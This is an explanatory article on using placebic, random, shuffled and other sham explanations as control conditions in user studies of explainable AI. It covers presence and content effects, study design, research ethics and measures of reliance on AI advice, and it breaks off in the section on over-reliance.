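# Placebo and random explanations as control conditions in user studies of explainable AI

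## What is a placebo explanation, and why compare a real one against it?

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to give people reasons for the outputs of machine-learning systems. When a bank's model flags a payment as likely fraud, for example, an explanation is the text, highlighting or chart that the designers present next to the flag as the reason for it. Designers hope that explanations will help people understand a system, follow it when it is right and notice when it is wrong. Researchers test this in user studies by comparing the results of a group that works with the explanations and a group that works without them.

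A placebo explanation is a control condition in user studies of explainable AI. It looks like an explanation but lacks the information a real one would carry, much as a sugar pill looks like a drug. The umbrella term is *sham explanation*. The oldest type is the *placebic explanation*, a sentence that is phrased as a reason but adds no new information, such as "because the algorithm calculated it". If people respond to a sham explanation just as they do to a real one, the information in the real one cannot be what caused their response.

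### The parts of a user study

Take an invented example. Participants read very short restaurant reviews and decide whether each is positive or negative. Next to the review "Soup cold, waiter wonderful" an AI suggests "positive", with a probability of 70%. Participants in the explanation group also see a heatmap, in which the colour of each word stands for how far it pushed the AI's answer up or down:

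| Soup | cold, | waiter | wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|
| no colour | light red | no colour | dark green |
| 0 | −0.225 | 0 | +0.425 |

Other designers would put the same explanation in a sentence, such as "The AI chose positive because 'wonderful' outweighed 'cold'." The participant makes a decision about each review and at the end fills in a questionnaire, typically by rating from 1 to 5 how much they agree with statements about trust and understanding. A comparison group, called the *no-explanation control*, reads the same reviews and gets the same AI suggestions without any explanation.

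Studies of professional work are set up in much the same way. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases on a screen that showed a model's risk score, a bar chart of what had driven the score, and a few written reasons. Participants marked each case as risk or no risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The researchers collected 3,735 reviews.

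*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 papers with user studies from five years of leading conferences and sorts the outcomes they measured into four groups: trust, understanding, usability, and the joint performance of person and AI. According to an earlier review it cites, only about 20% of projects that evaluate explanations involve human participants. The rest rely on measures that a computer can calculate alone.

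### Feature attribution and faithfulness

The heatmap above shows a *feature attribution*, an explanation that scores how much each input (here a word, elsewhere a pixel or a table column) contributed to the output. In a simple model, the scores may be directly readable, as the coefficients of a linear model are. For a complex model, a separate method has to estimate them from outside the model. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) lists LIME and SHAP as the methods most widely used in user studies. LIME fits a small, readable model to the large model's behaviour around a single case. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members.

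For example, suppose the AI's probability of "positive" is 0.50 when it sees neither "cold" nor "wonderful", 0.25 when it sees only "cold", 0.90 when it sees only "wonderful", and 0.70 when it sees both. Adding "wonderful" raises the output by 0.40 if it is added first and by 0.45 if it is added after "cold". Its Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, 0.425. The same procedure gives "cold" a value of −0.225. The two values sum to 0.20, the difference between the output with both words and the output with neither. "Soup" and "waiter" get zero because they never change the output.

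Two difficulties arise outside toy examples. A model with *d* inputs has 2 to the power *d* combinations of present and absent inputs, so software has to sample them. The analyst must also choose what replaces an "absent" input such as a customer's age, and the right choice is far from obvious. It could be zero, the average, or ages drawn from other customers. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight such choices, which can give different scores for the same case.

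An attribution can therefore be wrong about the model it describes. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. One common test deletes inputs in order of their claimed importance and measures how quickly the model's confidence in its original answer falls. In the restaurant example, deleting "wonderful" drops the output from 0.70 to 0.25, while deleting "waiter" doesn't change it. A heatmap with its darkest green on "waiter" would be unfaithful, even though many readers might find it sensible because the reviewer did like the waiter.

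For this reason, human ratings are a poor guide to faithfulness. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, cite Bernease Herman's warning that because people like simple explanations, a field that relies on their judgment may produce persuasive explanations rather than transparent systems. Computed measures such as faithfulness are also poor predictors of how clear or useful explanations are to people, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found when they checked such measures against what their analysts reported and did. User studies are therefore hard to avoid, and researchers must decide what to compare the explanations with.

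### The photocopier experiment

Psychologists tested an empty reason against a real one four decades before explainable AI researchers did. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) suspected that people often go through social exchanges without attending to what the other person says. They tested this on 120 adults at a library photocopier at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York.

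An experimenter sat at a table with a view of a copier. When someone had put their papers on the machine and was about to pay, the experimenter walked up, mentioned having 5 or 20 pages, and asked to go first, using one of three wordings chosen at random. Some people heard only the request, "May I use the xerox machine?" Others heard the request with an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a copier. The rest heard the request with a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

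The wordings pull two theories apart. If people process what they hear, the empty reason should do no better than no reason, because it adds nothing. If they run on a habit along the lines of "favour plus reason, so comply", the empty reason should do as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues expected habit to govern small favours and attention to return once the favour cost something. The results (the head counts follow from the percentages) came out as they had predicted:

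| Share who let the experimenter go first | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

An empty reason persuaded people to grant a small favour about as often as a real one did, but for a large favour it worked no better than giving no reason.

The famous small-favour result rests on a difference of five people. In the blog post *Mindlessness in the Interpretation of a Study on Mindlessness*, Gelman (2024) reanalysed the table. For small favours, the empty reason's lead over no reason is 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, just over two standard errors. When small and large favours are combined, compliance is 37.5% with no reason, 50% with an empty reason and 62.5% with a real one. The empty reason's lead is then 12.5 points with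 a standard error of about 11, which is compatible with no effect. The claim that the empty reason works for small favours but fails for large ones has weaker support than the small-favour result, because the difference between the two leads is 33 points with a standard error of 19.

The design also has weaknesses. The size of the favour depended partly on how many pages people brought, so those with more pages were more often counted in the small-favour group. One of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis.

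Replication has given the 1978 result little support. *Mindlessness or Mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports three field studies at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people. In the first, people complied less when the reason was something the asker could control ("because I don't want to wait") than when it was not ("because I feel really sick"). Inattention is hard to reconcile with this difference, since both sentences have the form of a reason. The other two field studies used Langer's requests alongside controllable reasons, and neither reproduced the 1978 result. A fourth study, in which 69 undergraduates were told to think the requests over, also suggested that people weigh the content.

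This was only a partial replication, with its own wordings and conditions. Langer and her co-authors replied that it did not change their view that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman searched for an exact replication and found none, though he says one may exist.

Retellings tend to leave out the results for large favours. Gelman quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people at the copier accepted almost any statement in the general form of an explanation. But three in four of those who heard the empty reason with a large favour refused. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people are easily satisfied with empty reasons. Its three-way comparison is the part worth borrowing, whatever the results.

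### What a no-explanation control leaves open

Suppose the heatmap group in the restaurant study reports more trust in the AI than the control group does. People may have learned from the heatmap how the AI works and liked what they learned, but the higher trust could also have other causes. People with heatmaps had more to look at and probably spent longer on each review. To them, the system appeared to put some effort into its answers. They may also have expected more of it from the start, because they had been told they would get an explanation. Any of these differences could raise trust ratings, even if the heatmap was uninformative or unfaithful to how the AI works.

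A third group with a sham explanation splits the overall difference into two parts:

(real − none) = (sham − none) + (real − sham)

The *presence effect* is the difference in outcome between showing users a sham explanation and showing them none, and it comes from seeing something that looks like a reason. The *content effect* is the difference between showing a real explanation and showing a sham. The two always add up to the total difference between a real explanation and none, but interpreting them as effects of presence and content assumes that the sham matches the real explanation in everything except the information it gives. Researchers have tried to meet this assumption in several ways, such as placing highlights at random or showing a genuine explanation from another case.

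Langer's table shows how much a two-group study can miss. For small favours, the real reason gained 34 points over no reason, of which 33 came from the presence of a reason and 1 from its content. For large favours it gained 18 points, all from content. (These figures come from the same noisy cells as before, so they are illustrations rather than estimates.) An experimenter who had left out the empty reason would have reported both times that giving a reason helps, and could not have seen from the data that any reason would do for small favours but only a proper one for large favours.

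If users benefit from the mere presence of an explanation, regardless of its content, a company can provide the same benefit with a stock sentence, and making explanations accurate adds nothing that users notice. A legal scholar or regulator would worry that a firm could use stock sentences to reassure people about an AI system that should concern them.

### The 2019 proposal and its uptake

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the photocopier study's design to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They quote the AI researcher Adrian Weller on the worry that a deployer might give users empty explanations to soothe them. To their knowledge, no user study had yet examined this. Their study compared no explanation, placebic explanations and real ones in a phone app that recommended meals.

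The placebic version of the app asked for personal details with the line "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real version told people that the algorithm would work out their calorie and nutrient needs and build a plan from them. The two versions differ less than their labels suggest, as one of the real sentences adds little to its placebic counterpart beyond a mention of nutritional values. The app was also a clickable mock-up with no recommender, so the "real" explanations had more content but could not be faithful to an actual model.

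In a study with ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues tentatively reported that people may say they trust placebic explanations about as much as real ones. They suggested that future studies consider a placebic explanation as a baseline, either replacing the no-explanation control or alongside it, because only then can researchers credit an effect to the content of an explanation. Using both controls is better, because a study with only the placebic one can measure the effect of content but cannot show whether the presence of an explanation has a large, small or negative effect.

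The recommendation soon entered the survey literature. Mohseni and colleagues write that studies usually compare an explainable system with a non-explainable one, or several types of explanation with each other. In one sentence of a long guideline on evaluating usefulness, they mention the placebic baseline as a proposal for measuring explanation content more accurately.

Rong and colleagues find three research questions in the 97 papers they reviewed: what effects explanations have, what effects different explanations have, and what else influences the outcomes. Sham controls fall between these questions, which may be part of why they are easy to overlook. Researchers asking whether explanations help tend to use a control group without explanations, while those asking which explanation is best tend to use a rival method. Ma's survey (dated 2022, published in 2024) complains more broadly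 that researchers with similar design goals measure their effects in different ways and that the field lacks a unified system of evaluation.

Some otherwise well-controlled studies still use a no-explanation control. In the 2026 fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, each participant saw cases under several conditions without knowing which type of attribution was on the screen. The layout stayed fixed, and the statistical model accounted for case difficulty and analyst experience. Compared with no explanation, none of the eight types of attribution made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made people more confident.

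The researchers see this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without good reason. Their design can distinguish the effects of real attributions with different content, but it cannot show whether a bar chart with bars of random length would have raised confidence just as much. That comparison would be the most useful one for a finding about unearned confidence.

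It is hard to say precisely how common sham controls are. The closest count covers human-computer interaction as a whole. For *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) searched a large digital library of computing research for papers about placebos and kept 27 after removing medical papers and passing mentions. Only four of the 27 compared a working system with a sham. Since all 27 papers discussed placebos, the share among user studies in general is presumably far lower.

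### Believing that an AI is helping

Kosch and colleagues use "placebo" to mean a fake AI, not an empty explanation. Their participants solved word puzzles, and the researchers told some of them beforehand that an AI would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty to suit them. No AI did this, and everyone got puzzles of the same difficulty.

In a first experiment with 369 people, those who believed an adaptive AI was helping them expected to do better, and still held that expectation after the task. In a second experiment, 100 people each worked both with and without the supposed AI, and they also rated their own performance higher when they thought they had help. Error rates with and without the supposed AI did not differ significantly in either experiment. Kosch and colleagues found that people with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but this correlation could simply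 mean that good puzzle-solvers expect to do well.

A later experiment did find a change in performance. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, Kloft and colleagues (2023) gave people a letter-recognition task, once alone and once with an AI assistant that did not exist. Half the participants heard that the AI was reliable and would improve their performance, and half heard that it was unreliable and would worsen it. Both groups worked faster when they believed the AI was on. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, a news article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), reports similar results from an online repetition. In it, Robin Welsch, who worked on both the puzzle and the letter experiments, concludes that many studies in the field may have been skewed in favour of AI systems.

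In a study of explanations, this effect should largely cancel out, because the explanation group and the control group both know that an AI is advising them. Any extra expectation that the explanation itself creates does not cancel out. Warning participants that the explanations may be useless may not remove it either. In the letter experiment, people sped up even when the researchers had told them to expect a harmful AI, though that experiment concerned belief in an AI rather than in its explanations.

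## Which sham explanation isolates which effect?

Suppose three groups of people rate their trust in an AI from 1 to 5. The average rating is 3.0 in the group that saw no explanation, 3.6 in the group that saw a placebic sentence, and 3.7 in the group that saw a real explanation. The presence effect is then 0.6 (3.6 − 3.0) and the content effect is 0.1 (3.7 − 3.6), so most of the extra trust seems to come from being given something that looks like a reason.

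Suppose the researchers had picked a different sham, a heatmap coloured in absurd places, and people who saw it rated the AI only 2.8.

| Sham | None | Sham rating | Real | Presence effect | Content effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebic sentence | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Absurd heatmap | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 | −0.2 | +0.9 | +0.7 |

The real explanation and its rating are the same in both rows, but the content effect rises from 0.1 to 0.9 because the sham is different. Participants rated the real explanation 0.1 higher than an empty sentence and 0.9 higher than a picture that makes the AI look broken. Both figures are correct, but they measure different comparisons, so a content effect means little unless the researchers describe the sham they used.

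Kosch and colleagues use "placebo study" for a comparison between a sham and a plain baseline, which measures the presence effect, and "placebo-controlled study" for a comparison between a sham and a working system, which measures the content effect. About a dozen of the papers in their search made the first comparison, roughly three times as many as made the second, so researchers in these papers more often tested whether a sham affects people than whether their own system does better than one. Most of this work concerned fake features, such as a game falsely described as adapting its difficulty.

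### Placebic text

A placebic explanation takes something the participant already knows and phrases it as a reason. Ooge, Kato and Verbert used one in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, which studied Wiski, a website that recommends maths exercises to secondary-school pupils. Their placebo group read that an exercise "is recommended because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated".

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used placebic explanations in a chess tutor. Learners practised puzzles on two tactics, the fork (one piece attacks two others at once) and the pin (a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it). When a learner made a mistake, the tutor recommended a move. The placebic group also read "This move is the most advantageous", which they could have guessed because the tutor recommended only the best moves. The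 real-explanation group read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" for the same move.

The placebo group and the real-explanation group both get a sentence of advice from the same source, but only the real explanation contains new information. Placebic text also has the advantage of being true. The recommended move is the best one, and Wiski's algorithm did calculate the exercise, so the text doesn't teach people anything false about the AI.

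Participants soon recognise a placebic explanation that repeats one stock sentence, because real explanations change from case to case. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) avoided this problem by using different placebic texts for different kinds of case. Participants chose the age at which fictional people should start drawing Social Security, the American state pension, to collect the most over their lifetimes. For one person with a long life expectancy, the placebic text was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The real explanation was that someone with a long lifespan should file later because this raises the monthly payments.

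These two texts have 14 and 16 words. For a couple with short lifespans, the placebic text has 33 words and the real one 19, so length alone does not explain the real explanations' advantage. Shymanski and colleagues' placebic texts mostly restated facts that participants already had, and they caution that other kinds, such as tautologies or off-topic remarks, may work differently.

### Random highlighting

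For example, the real heatmap for the restaurant review "Soup cold, waiter wonderful" has light red on "cold" and dark green on "wonderful". The simplest random version puts the same two colours on randomly chosen words. This keeps the amount of colour on the screen the same but removes the link between the colours and the model's reasons.

Placing a heatmap's marks at random removes most of its correct information, but not all of it. There are 12 ways to place one red and one green mark on four words, and one of them is the real heatmap. In three of the 12, including the real one, "wonderful" keeps its green mark. Participants who see one of these three get an explanation that is at least partly correct, which makes the sham look better and the content effect smaller.

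If the real explanation marks *k* of *n* words and the sham marks *k* words at random, they share *k*²/*n* words on average by chance. With two marks in a four-word review, the average overlap is one word, which is half of the explanation. With ten marks in a 100-word review, it is also one word, but only a tenth of the explanation. About two thirds of the random shams for the longer review still share at least one word with the real explanation.

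It is better to use long texts, keep the original draw and report any overlap than to redraw until nothing overlaps. In the short review, redrawing would always put the colours on "Soup" and "waiter". Attentive participants could learn from this that the coloured words are the ones to ignore, and the sham would then carry information.

Random highlights can also fall on words such as "the" and "of", which makes the explanation look broken. It looks more plausible if each noun highlighted in the real explanation is swapped for a random noun from the text, and each adjective for a random adjective. In an image, colouring single pixels at random looks like television static, while moving the coloured patches of a real heatmap to random positions preserves its general look. For a bar chart, the researcher can keep the bars and shuffle the labels.

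### Shuffled explanations

A researcher can also create a sham without new material by giving each case the explanation of another. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this with forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Large language models turned the SHAP scores for each forecast into a text of at most six bullet points and 200 words. In one condition the text described the forecast on display, and in another it described the forecast for a different week. Lukassen and colleagues call the mismatched text a placebo, though it has content, unlike a placebo such as "the algorithm calculated it".

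They used a *derangement*, a reordering that leaves nothing in its original place, so that no week kept its own text. Three cases A, B and C can receive the explanations in six orders, and only two of these, BCA and CAB, are derangements. With more cases, about 37% of orders are derangements, so software can reshuffle until it finds one, which takes fewer than three attempts on average.

On average, an ordinary shuffle leaves one case with its own explanation, however many cases there are. This hardly matters in a study with 60 cases, but with ten, a tenth of the "sham" explanations would be real, and the measured content effect would shrink by a tenth.

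Shuffled explanations match the real ones more closely than any other sham does. They are the same texts assigned to different cases, so length, vocabulary, tone and layout are identical across the set. But they still describe the right model. If the model relies mainly on last week's consumption, most of the texts will mention this, and readers can learn it even from a text about the wrong week. Comparing real and shuffled explanations therefore measures only the value of information about the particular case. The effect of general information about the model is counted in the presence effect, where a careless reader could mistake it for a reaction to simply seeing text. Researchers who want to know whether people learn how a model works should add a sham without such information.

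Shuffled explanations can also be easy to spot. For example, "The AI chose positive because 'wonderful' outweighed 'cold'" makes no sense under a review that contains neither word. Shuffling only among cases with the same AI answer hides some of these mismatches and prevents a sham explanation from contradicting the answer it is supposed to support. However, the sham explanations then overlap more with the real ones, because similar cases have similar explanations.

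In this experiment, LLMs stood in for human readers and judged how large each forecast's error was. Their reported confidence was similar with the right text and the wrong one. Because the models did not need to remember earlier prompts, Lukassen and colleagues could present the same 60 weeks in every condition. A human study would have to show each case to each person only once, because someone who saw the same week three times with different texts would notice the swap.

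### Heatmaps that ignore the model

For images, a "bottom-up saliency map" is a more believable sham explanation than random patches. It marks the parts of an image that tend to catch the human eye, and an algorithm calculates it from the image alone. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) had people study images along with a classifier's answers and then predict its answers to new images. Some people saw no explanation, others saw real heatmaps, and a control group saw bottom-up saliency maps.

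Colin and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that any heatmap makes people more engaged in the task. Their control suits this purpose because it is a sensible-looking heatmap that follows the shapes in the image. For the same reason, its overlap with the real heatmap isn't random. In one task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. If the animal stands out most in the image, the control heatmap leads people away from the answer. The same heatmap would be a decent explanation of a classifier that did look at the animal. Researchers who use this control should therefore measure its overlap with the real heatmap for each image.

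The husky task shows the same pattern as the absurd heatmap above. Colin and colleagues divide people's accuracy with an explanation by the accuracy of people without one, so a score of 1 means no difference. The sham explanation scored 0.95 and the best real method scored 1.34. Because these scores are ratios, the total effect of 1.34 is the product of a presence effect of 0.95 and a content effect of 1.41. The content effect is larger than the total because people did slightly worse with the sham than with no explanation.

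Colin and colleagues take this as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak because the control scored 0.94 in a second task, which used photos of foxes, but 1.02 in a third, which used leaves.

Shams can also come from a test that computer scientists designed for heatmap software. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, which erased what the network had learned, and produced the heatmaps again. A heatmap that reflects that learning should change completely. With some methods the heatmaps hardly changed, and they resembled the output of a program that traces the outlines in a photo.

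Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from trained and scrambled networks as a check that needs no participants, but the scrambled heatmaps can also serve as shams. They keep the same image, software and colours, and lack only the learned content. If a method fails the check, its real and sham heatmaps look alike and no user study will find a difference between them, so the check is worth running before paying participants. If a method passes, the scrambled heatmaps may look so noisy that participants become suspicious.

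### Matching the rest, and checking what people noticed

Most shams differ from the real explanation in more than content. In Ooge and colleagues' study, the real explanation had two pieces of text and a chart of how many attempts other pupils had needed, while the placebo was a single sentence. When pupils who saw the real explanation rated the site as more transparent, they could have been responding to the information or just to the presence of a chart. A placebo with an irrelevant chart would have separated these two effects.

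Timing matters as well. In the chess study, the rest of the screen blurred for a moment when an explanation appeared. Shymanski and colleagues had expected placebic explanations to please people more than none, found no such difference, and suspect that the interruption annoyed them. The blur may also have affected the practice scores, because they calculated the score for each puzzle as

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

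A learner who solves a puzzle in two moves and 50 seconds scores 0.100. If the clock kept running during ten seconds of blur, the same performance would score 0.091. The presence effect in this study therefore combines the effects of an explanation and a delay. Blurring the screen for every group, or for none, would have removed the problem.

The presence effect can't be measured for some outcomes, because the no-explanation group can't report them. In the pension study, Shymanski and colleagues asked only the two groups with explanations how satisfied they were with the AI and how much its explanations helped. They can therefore compare real with placebic explanations on these ratings, but they can't compare either with no explanation.

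When people have to predict an AI's answer, as in Colin and colleagues' tasks, an explanation can give that answer away. Participants can guess "positive" from a mostly green heatmap without understanding why the AI chose it. A sham with random colours would lack this hint, so the hint's effect would count as part of the content effect. Colin and colleagues avoided this by showing heatmaps only during the learning phase, not during the test.

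Even a well-matched sham can fail if participants recognize it as a sham. Kosch and colleagues point out that patients in a drug trial cannot tell a sugar pill from the drug, whereas users can often tell which version of a system they have. Rong and colleagues recommend attention checks and manipulation checks. Researchers who use shams need to check both whether participants noticed an explanation and whether they thought it was empty.

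Comments in Ooge and colleagues' questionnaire show that one pupil with the real explanation hadn't really read it, and that two of the 13 pupils without any explanation seemed to believe they had received one. Most of those with the placebo noticed that it was meaningless, though one trusted the algorithm precisely because the site said the algorithm had chosen the exercise.

Researchers do better to analyse all the pupils, including those who noticed that the placebo explanation was empty, and to report how many noticed. Excluding them would remove critical readers from the placebo group only, leaving it more credulous than the other groups, so the groups would no longer be comparable despite random assignment. If most pupils in the placebo group noticed, the presence effect includes their reaction to being given an empty explanation.

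The real explanations also need to be checked for faithfulness to the model. Rong and colleagues criticize most user studies for not doing this beforehand, and warn that a study with unfaithful explanations may measure only a placebo effect. If the supposedly real explanations are shams, comparing their results with those of another sham does not isolate the effect of explanation content.

### The dispute over random baselines

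Researchers disagree about whether random explanations make a fair comparison. Shymanski and colleagues write in the pension study that random, misleading or outright false explanations are "generally not appropriate as a baseline". They give no argument there, but their chess study suggests one. They expect in that study that almost any explanation will please people more than none, except obviously false ones. They also distinguish their placebic texts from the meaningless heatmaps that lowered people's estimates of an image classifier's accuracy in an experiment by Nourani and colleagues. Those heatmaps contradicted what people expected to see, whereas a placebic sentence does not. On this view, an absurd sham lowers the baseline and makes any real explanation look better by comparison, as in the example with the rating of 2.8.

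Rong and colleagues generally recommend including a group without explanations, and they recommend adding random explanations when a study compares several explanation methods. They observe that one method will always come out best in such a comparison, even if none of them is useful. Including random explanations shows whether the best method does better than chance. Colin and colleagues call their uninformative heatmap "critical" because, without it, a benefit of real heatmaps could be due to extra engagement.

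The distinction between the two kinds of sham is less clear than the dispute suggests. Ooge and colleagues describe Nourani's meaningless heatmaps as placebo explanations. Shymanski and colleagues distinguish the heatmaps from placebo explanations in the chess study, but list them as placebic explanations in the pension study.

Shymanski's rule also suits text better than pictures. A sentence can be true but uninformative, whereas any colour on a heatmap means that the coloured word counted. Even a uniform colour would mean that every word counted equally. Researchers who study heatmaps must therefore either accept a false sham or use a placebic sentence, which differs from a heatmap in format. If they reject both, they can only compare heatmaps with a condition that has no explanation.

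The objection to random baselines is strongest for ratings of trust and satisfaction, because one silly picture can spoil someone's opinion of the whole system. It is weaker when a study measures what people can do. If people predict a model's answers just as well after seeing random heatmaps as after seeing real ones, they learned nothing extra from the real ones. But random heatmaps may also confuse people, so better predictions with real heatmaps are only weak evidence that the real ones help. For ratings, a placebic or shuffled explanation is a stricter control than a random one.

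The choice of sham follows from what the researchers want to know:

| Research question | Suitable sham | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Would any sentence phrased as a reason do as well? | Placebic text | Readers notice that it is empty |
| Does it matter which words or pixels have colour? | Random highlighting | It looks broken, or overlaps with the real explanation |
| Does the explanation have to be about this case? | Shuffled explanation | It still teaches people about the model |
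| Does a heatmap do more than get people to look at the image? | Heatmap of what catches the eye | It happens to agree with the model, or points away from the answer |
| Does the heatmap depend on what the model has learned? | Heatmap from a model with random weights | It looks the same as the real one, or like noise |

None of these replaces the no-explanation control.

### Persuasive falsehoods

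A false explanation written to convince people of a wrong answer does not belong in this table, because its content is chosen to mislead. If it were the control, a study could not separate the benefit of the real explanation from the harm of the false one. Lukassen and colleagues cite two papers, by Ajwani and colleagues (2024) and Fan and colleagues (2026), on how LLM explanations can sustain people's trust in incorrect answers through fluent wording and framing.

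In a hypothetical study, an AI gives a wrong answer, and 40% of people follow it with no explanation, 45% with a shuffled explanation, 35% with a real one, and 65% with a persuasive false one. The real explanation reduces errors by 10 percentage points compared with the shuffled one and by 30 compared with the persuasive false one. But 20 of those 30 points arise because the false explanation misleads more people than the shuffled one does, so a researcher who reported all 30 as the benefit of real explanations would overstate it.

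Studies of persuasive false explanations are still useful for security and regulation because they show how much harm a manipulative or mistaken system could do. In these studies, the false explanation is the treatment, so it needs its own control, such as a shuffled explanation of similar length and fluency.

An explanation can also mislead even when it describes the model accurately. In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues fed the forecasting model corrupted data and had LLMs describe its reasoning faithfully. The descriptions made the LLM readers less likely to flag these forecasts as unreliable. The experiment tested the effect of real explanations when a model fails, so here too the explanations were a treatment rather than a control.

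### Objections to sham explanations

No sham is neutral. Placebic text can irritate people, random colours can confuse them, and people can learn something from shuffled texts. Comparing a real explanation with a sham therefore can't measure *the* effect of content, but it is still useful. A researcher can include two shams that are likely to err in different directions and check whether the conclusion holds against both. In the example at the start, the real explanation beats both shams, so the direction of the content effect holds up, but its size could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

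A sham explanation can help show what caused an effect even if no real product would include it. Real products rarely contain random heatmaps, so people's reactions to them are of little practical interest, although a method that fails Adebayo's check may produce something similar without anyone noticing. Placebic text is a realistic product feature. Eiband and colleagues suggested using it as a placeholder when there is too little information for a real explanation. Shymanski and colleagues think it suits users who want only a quick sanity check, such as a patient who wants to know that a prescription is for their illness but not how the chemistry works. Ooge and colleagues advise against placeholders, because the placebo group in their small sample gave the site its lowest median rating for integrity.

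The ethical objection is more serious, because many of these studies mislead participants, though to different degrees. A placebic sentence about a working algorithm is true and misleads only by seeming informative. A random or shuffled explanation misstates why the AI gave its answer. Kosch and colleagues went further and told participants about an AI that did not exist.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the study's value justifies it and no method without deception would work. Researchers must then explain the deception as early as they can, preferably at the end of the session, and let people withdraw their data. Drug trials need less deception because patients agree in advance that they may receive a placebo. Studies of explanations could do the same by telling participants at the start that some explanations may not reflect how the AI works.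 But participants who read this warning will probably examine every explanation more critically, including the real ones, so the study would measure the reactions of warned users, who are not the most important users for many products.

An ethics committee approved the study by Ooge and colleagues, which involved minors. The researchers gave pupils and teachers a leaflet about the research, offered a substitute task to anyone who did not want to take part, and asked parents to sign for pupils under 16. They do not mention telling the placebo group afterwards that its explanations had been uninformative. The placebo was a true sentence about a maths exercise, so not telling the pupils could do little harm.

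Debriefing matters more when people might act on what they have read. A random explanation in a study about pensions could leave someone with a false rule about when to retire, and telling them only that some explanations were not real would not correct it. The researchers would have to say which ones were false and what the right reasons were.

Performance bonuses can also raise a question of fairness. Shymanski and colleagues paid bonuses for accurate choices in the pension test, and participants given real explanations earned more than those given placebic ones. Paying everyone the best group's average bonus after the study would preserve the incentive during the test and compensate those given placebic explanations.

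## How is reliance on an AI's advice measured?

In most of the examples so far, presence and content effects were differences in ratings. A high trust rating doesn't show that someone follows the AI's advice, let alone at the right times. *Reliance* is what people do with the advice, so researchers measure it from people's decisions. Questionnaires are a rough substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance explained less than a fifth of the variation in how often people followed the AI.

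Most experiments use a *two-step procedure*, in which participants decide alone, then see the AI's advice, and then make a final decision. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 asked for a decision before the advice as well as after it. Imagine that people judge 100 restaurant reviews in this way, each as positive or negative. On their own they get 60 right, and the AI gets 75 right:

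| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | 45 | 15 |
| Person wrong at first | 30 | 10 |

Because there are only two possible answers, the person and the AI agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. They therefore agree in 55 cases (45 + 10) and disagree in 45 (30 + 15). Advice can change the outcome only in the 45 disagreements, provided that nobody drops an answer the AI supports. People rarely do this. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) observed it in 0.68% of cases in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*

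Now let three groups get the same advice with no explanation, a sham explanation or a real one. They switch to the AI's answer this often:

| | No explanation | Sham | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches in the 30 cases where only the AI is right | 12 | 18 | 22 |
| Switches in the 15 cases where only the person is right | 3 | 6 | 2 |

### Agreement and switching

The two simplest measures count how often people end up with the AI's answer:

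agreement = final decisions that match the AI's advice / all decisions

switching = disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer / all initial disagreements

Without an explanation, agreement is 70% (55 + 12 + 3) and switching is 33% (15 of 45). With either the sham or the real explanation, agreement rises to 79% and switching to 53%.

A researcher who measured only agreement would report a presence effect of 9 points and a content effect of zero, and might conclude that nobody used the information in the explanation. But the real-explanation group gets 80 reviews right (60 + 22 − 2), while the sham group gets 72 (60 + 18 − 6). Both groups switched 24 times, but the real explanation helped people choose better when to switch. Measures of agreement and switching can't detect this difference because they don't take into account whether the advice was right.

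### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Over-reliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. As rates, they are usually:

over-reliance = final decisions that match wrong advice / all cases of wrong advice

under-reliance = final decisions that reject right advice / all cases of right advice

In the group without explanations, participants followed 13 of the 25 pieces of wrong advice in their final decisions, an over-reliance rate of 52%. In three of these 13 cases, the participant switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. In the other ten, the participant had already made the same mistake.

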